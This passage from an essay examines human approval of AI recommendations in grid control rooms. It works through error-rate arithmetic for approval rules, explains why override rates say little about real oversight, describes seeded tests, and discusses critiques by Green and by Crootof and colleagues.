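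Human reviewers can get bored or assume that a colleague is watching. A second calculation avoids those problems, but people still have to respond to it sensibly. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. An independent check could therefore lead operators to reject more good proposals as well as more bad ones. It will help most if it shows where the two calculations differ, such as the one line that the EMS predicts will overload, so that the operator can find out which is right.

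### Regular manual drills

The case for drills goes back at least to Bainbridge (1983), who studied how people operate automated industrial plants. When an operator has to take over manually, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so unusual actions are needed. Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs above-average skill and a lighter workload. But automation tends to give operators less practice and leave them the hardest cases.

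There seems to be no direct test of whether regular drills help operators catch bad AI advice. Operators who plan switching by hand every month should be faster at it and may spot a strange proposal more easily. But the students in the AutoCAMS experiments had all recently learned to diagnose faults by hand, and many still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Drills are therefore better justified as preparation for working without the tool than as a way to reduce over-trust.

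### How approval can increase errors

A rule that a person must approve every AI recommendation has two effects, because the operator will catch some wrong recommendations and reject some right ones. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, d the chance that the operator catches a wrong one, and f the chance that the operator rejects a right one. The share of decisions that are wrong is then:

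error rate = (1 − r)(1 − d) + rf

Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time, and its operator catches half of the wrong recommendations and rejects 3% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong, and the operator lets 10 of them through. The operator also rejects about 29 of the 980 right ones. Compared with following the tool every time, requiring approval raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to about 39, or from 2% to about 3.9%.

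Some mistakes are much worse than others, though. If catching an error costs nothing, approval is still worthwhile when:

cost of a wrong acceptance ÷ cost of a wrong rejection > rf ÷ ((1 − r)d)

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.0294 ÷ 0.01, so a wrong acceptance has to be more than 2.94 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. This threshold rises steeply as the tool improves, even if the operator's performance stays the same.

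| Share of recommendations that are right | Error rate without approval | Error rate with approval | Approval pays if a wrong acceptance costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 12.4% | 0.24 times a wrong rejection |
| 95% | 5% | 5.35% | 1.14 times |
| 98% | 2% | 3.94% | 2.94 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.05% | 60 times |

Suppose a bad switching action costs €200,000 on average, because it sometimes causes an outage. Rejecting a good one costs €2,000, because the company has to pay a power plant to change its output instead. The ratio is 100, so approval saves money even for the tool that is right 99.9% of the time. For a tool that picks the cheapest offers of balancing energy, as Swissgrid's does, the two mistakes may cost about the same. Approval would then lose money in three of the four rows, which supports Swissgrid's decision to automate the step.

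This calculation overstates the benefit of approval because it leaves out the time that checks take and the difficulty of finding a better remedy. If each check takes six minutes, 1,000 checks take 100 hours of an operator's time. In the meal experiment, even with cognitive forcing, people gave a different wrong answer for 65% of the meals that the AI got wrong. If the operator's own remedy were right only 80% of the time, the error rate for the 98% tool would be 4.14%.

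The formula also helps in choosing safeguards. For the 98% tool, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so needless rejections cause most of the mistakes. Raising the operator's catch rate from 50% to 80% would cut the error rate only to 3.34%. Lowering needless rejections from 3% to 1% would cut it to 1.98%, slightly below the 2% rate without human approval. A safeguard that makes operators suspicious of everything may therefore do harm, unless the errors it catches are very serious.

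Real experiments have produced similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Few of those tasks probably resembled grid operation, but the review is a good reason not to assume that adding a person makes a system more accurate.

### What an override rate can't show

Companies can easily count how often operators reject a tool's recommendations. This override rate is (1 − r)d + rf, so even a company that knows the tool's accuracy, r, can't calculate d and f from the override rate alone. Regulators could therefore mistake a healthy number of rejections for evidence of oversight. The three operators below all use the 98% tool and have the same override rate.

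| | Wrong recommendations caught | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 0% | 4.02% | 3.94% | 5.94% |
| Operator B | 50% | 3.00% | 3.94% | 3.94% |
| Operator C | 100% | 1.98% | 3.94% | 1.94% |

Operator A regularly rejects proposals but has never caught a bad one. A company that required a minimum override rate would be satisfied with all three.

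A useful measure has to separate four outcomes. In Mishra and colleagues' terms, Operator B would have about 951 cases of correct adherence, 10 of detrimental adherence, 10 of corrective overriding and 29 of detrimental overriding in the 1,000 recommendations above. To count these outcomes in real shifts, engineers would have to work out afterwards which recommendations were right, which they could do by rerunning each case in a simulator with the measurements that later arrived. The counts would be imperfect because nobody knows exactly what would have happened if an operator had decided differently.

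*Seeded tests* avoid much of this difficulty. Trainers plant wrong recommendations among good ones and record which errors operators catch. Some errors should be subtle, such as a proposal based on an hour-old reading, because catching absurd proposals is little evidence that operators would catch realistic ones. The test also needs good proposals that look unusual, to measure needless rejections.

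Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise. If an operator catches 10 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Few companies could plant 100 errors for each operator, but a company could combine results across a control room and use them to judge the tool and the training instead of individual operators.

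A test that plants wrong proposals will probably make operators look better than they are, because seeing one every few minutes makes them suspicious, while on a real shift they might not see one for months. Trainers can reduce this effect by making errors rarer, for example two in 50 proposals. Planting errors in live operation would be more realistic, but the company would have to ensure that no planted proposal could reach the equipment and avoid testing when operators were busy. A simulator is safer, and the test also gives operators the kind of practice that worked in AutoCAMS.

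### Do approval rules protect weak tools?

Some legal scholars and social scientists think human approval rules can do harm even when companies follow them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often can't. The policies then make flawed tools seem acceptable because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, so neither the vendor nor the agency has to fix the tool.

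Green wrote about government decisions such as those on benefits and bail, but the argument also applies to parts of infrastructure law. If a company cites the operator's approval to argue that an AI tool falls outside NERC's CIP standards, the person's presence reduces scrutiny of the tool, as Green fears.

Another objection is that the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failures despite having little real control. Green cites the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the technology and the company behind it.

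This objection is only partly true of control rooms, because the company still pays any fine, even if an operator approved the action. But an operator who gets 40 proposals an hour and has no time to check them could still lose their career over one of them. The objection is strongest where a company sets a pace too fast for anyone to oversee the tool properly.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, object to adding a person to a decision carelessly, though they are neither for nor against giving decisions to people in general. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a person to make up for a machine's weakness and expect to get the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, such as the person no longer checking because the machine is usually right.

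Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify the person's role, since different roles need different conditions. Correcting errors takes time and independent information. A person who provides resilience must be able to run the grid if the tool fails, which takes practice. A person who provides accountability mainly needs real authority over the decision. If the purpose is only friction (slowing the system down), a two-minute delay might work as well. NERC advises that operators should have the "final input" but doesn't specify which of these roles they would serve.

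Both works propose shifting regulators' attention from the individual to the system. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then submit the case to public review. Crootof and colleagues point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already consider the equipment, the people and the organisation together. NERC's design reviews for remedial action schemes are a partial model for the grid, but they don't require evidence about operators because the schemes act automatically.

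### What people add

People who favour human approval argue that operators have information the tool lacks. Experts doing realistic work may also be less prone to over-trust than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, AI improved performance overall. The automation bias rate was about 7%, but this counted only cases in which wrong advice made people overturn an initially correct evaluation, so it can't be compared directly with the students' error rates.

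The survey is a good reason not to apply the students' 43% error rate directly to a control room. It doesn't show that experts are safe from over-trust, since the professional pilots in the icing experiment also followed wrong advice. Context also helps only when the operator knows something the tool doesn't. The participant in the ACAT trial rightly rejected advice to disconnect customers because they knew of cheaper remedies. An operator whose screens draw on the same data as the tool has much less to add, and that will become more common as companies feed outage notes, weather and maintenance records into their AI tools.

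The argument that approval keeps operators skilled is weaker, because approving a plan takes different skills from making one. An operator could approve thousands of switching proposals and still lose the ability to write one. A company that wants to preserve manual skills should schedule manual work, whether or not operators also approve the AI's proposals.

The strongest argument for requiring human approval is that even a poor check can be worth having if it occasionally prevents a disaster. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 is disastrous, and the operator catches only 5% of those while rejecting 3% of the good ones. Approval is worthwhile if a disaster costs more than about 6,000 times as much as a needless rejection, and a regional blackout could easily cost more than that.

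A company should compare human approval with other safeguards, not only with having no check. A relay or a fixed limit on the size of automated actions may prevent more of the same disasters, with fewer needless rejections and no delay. Engineers can set such limits only for dangers they have anticipated, so an operator's approval adds most in unfamiliar situations that develop over minutes or hours. In a collapse as fast as Spain's, waiting for approval may only delay the right action.
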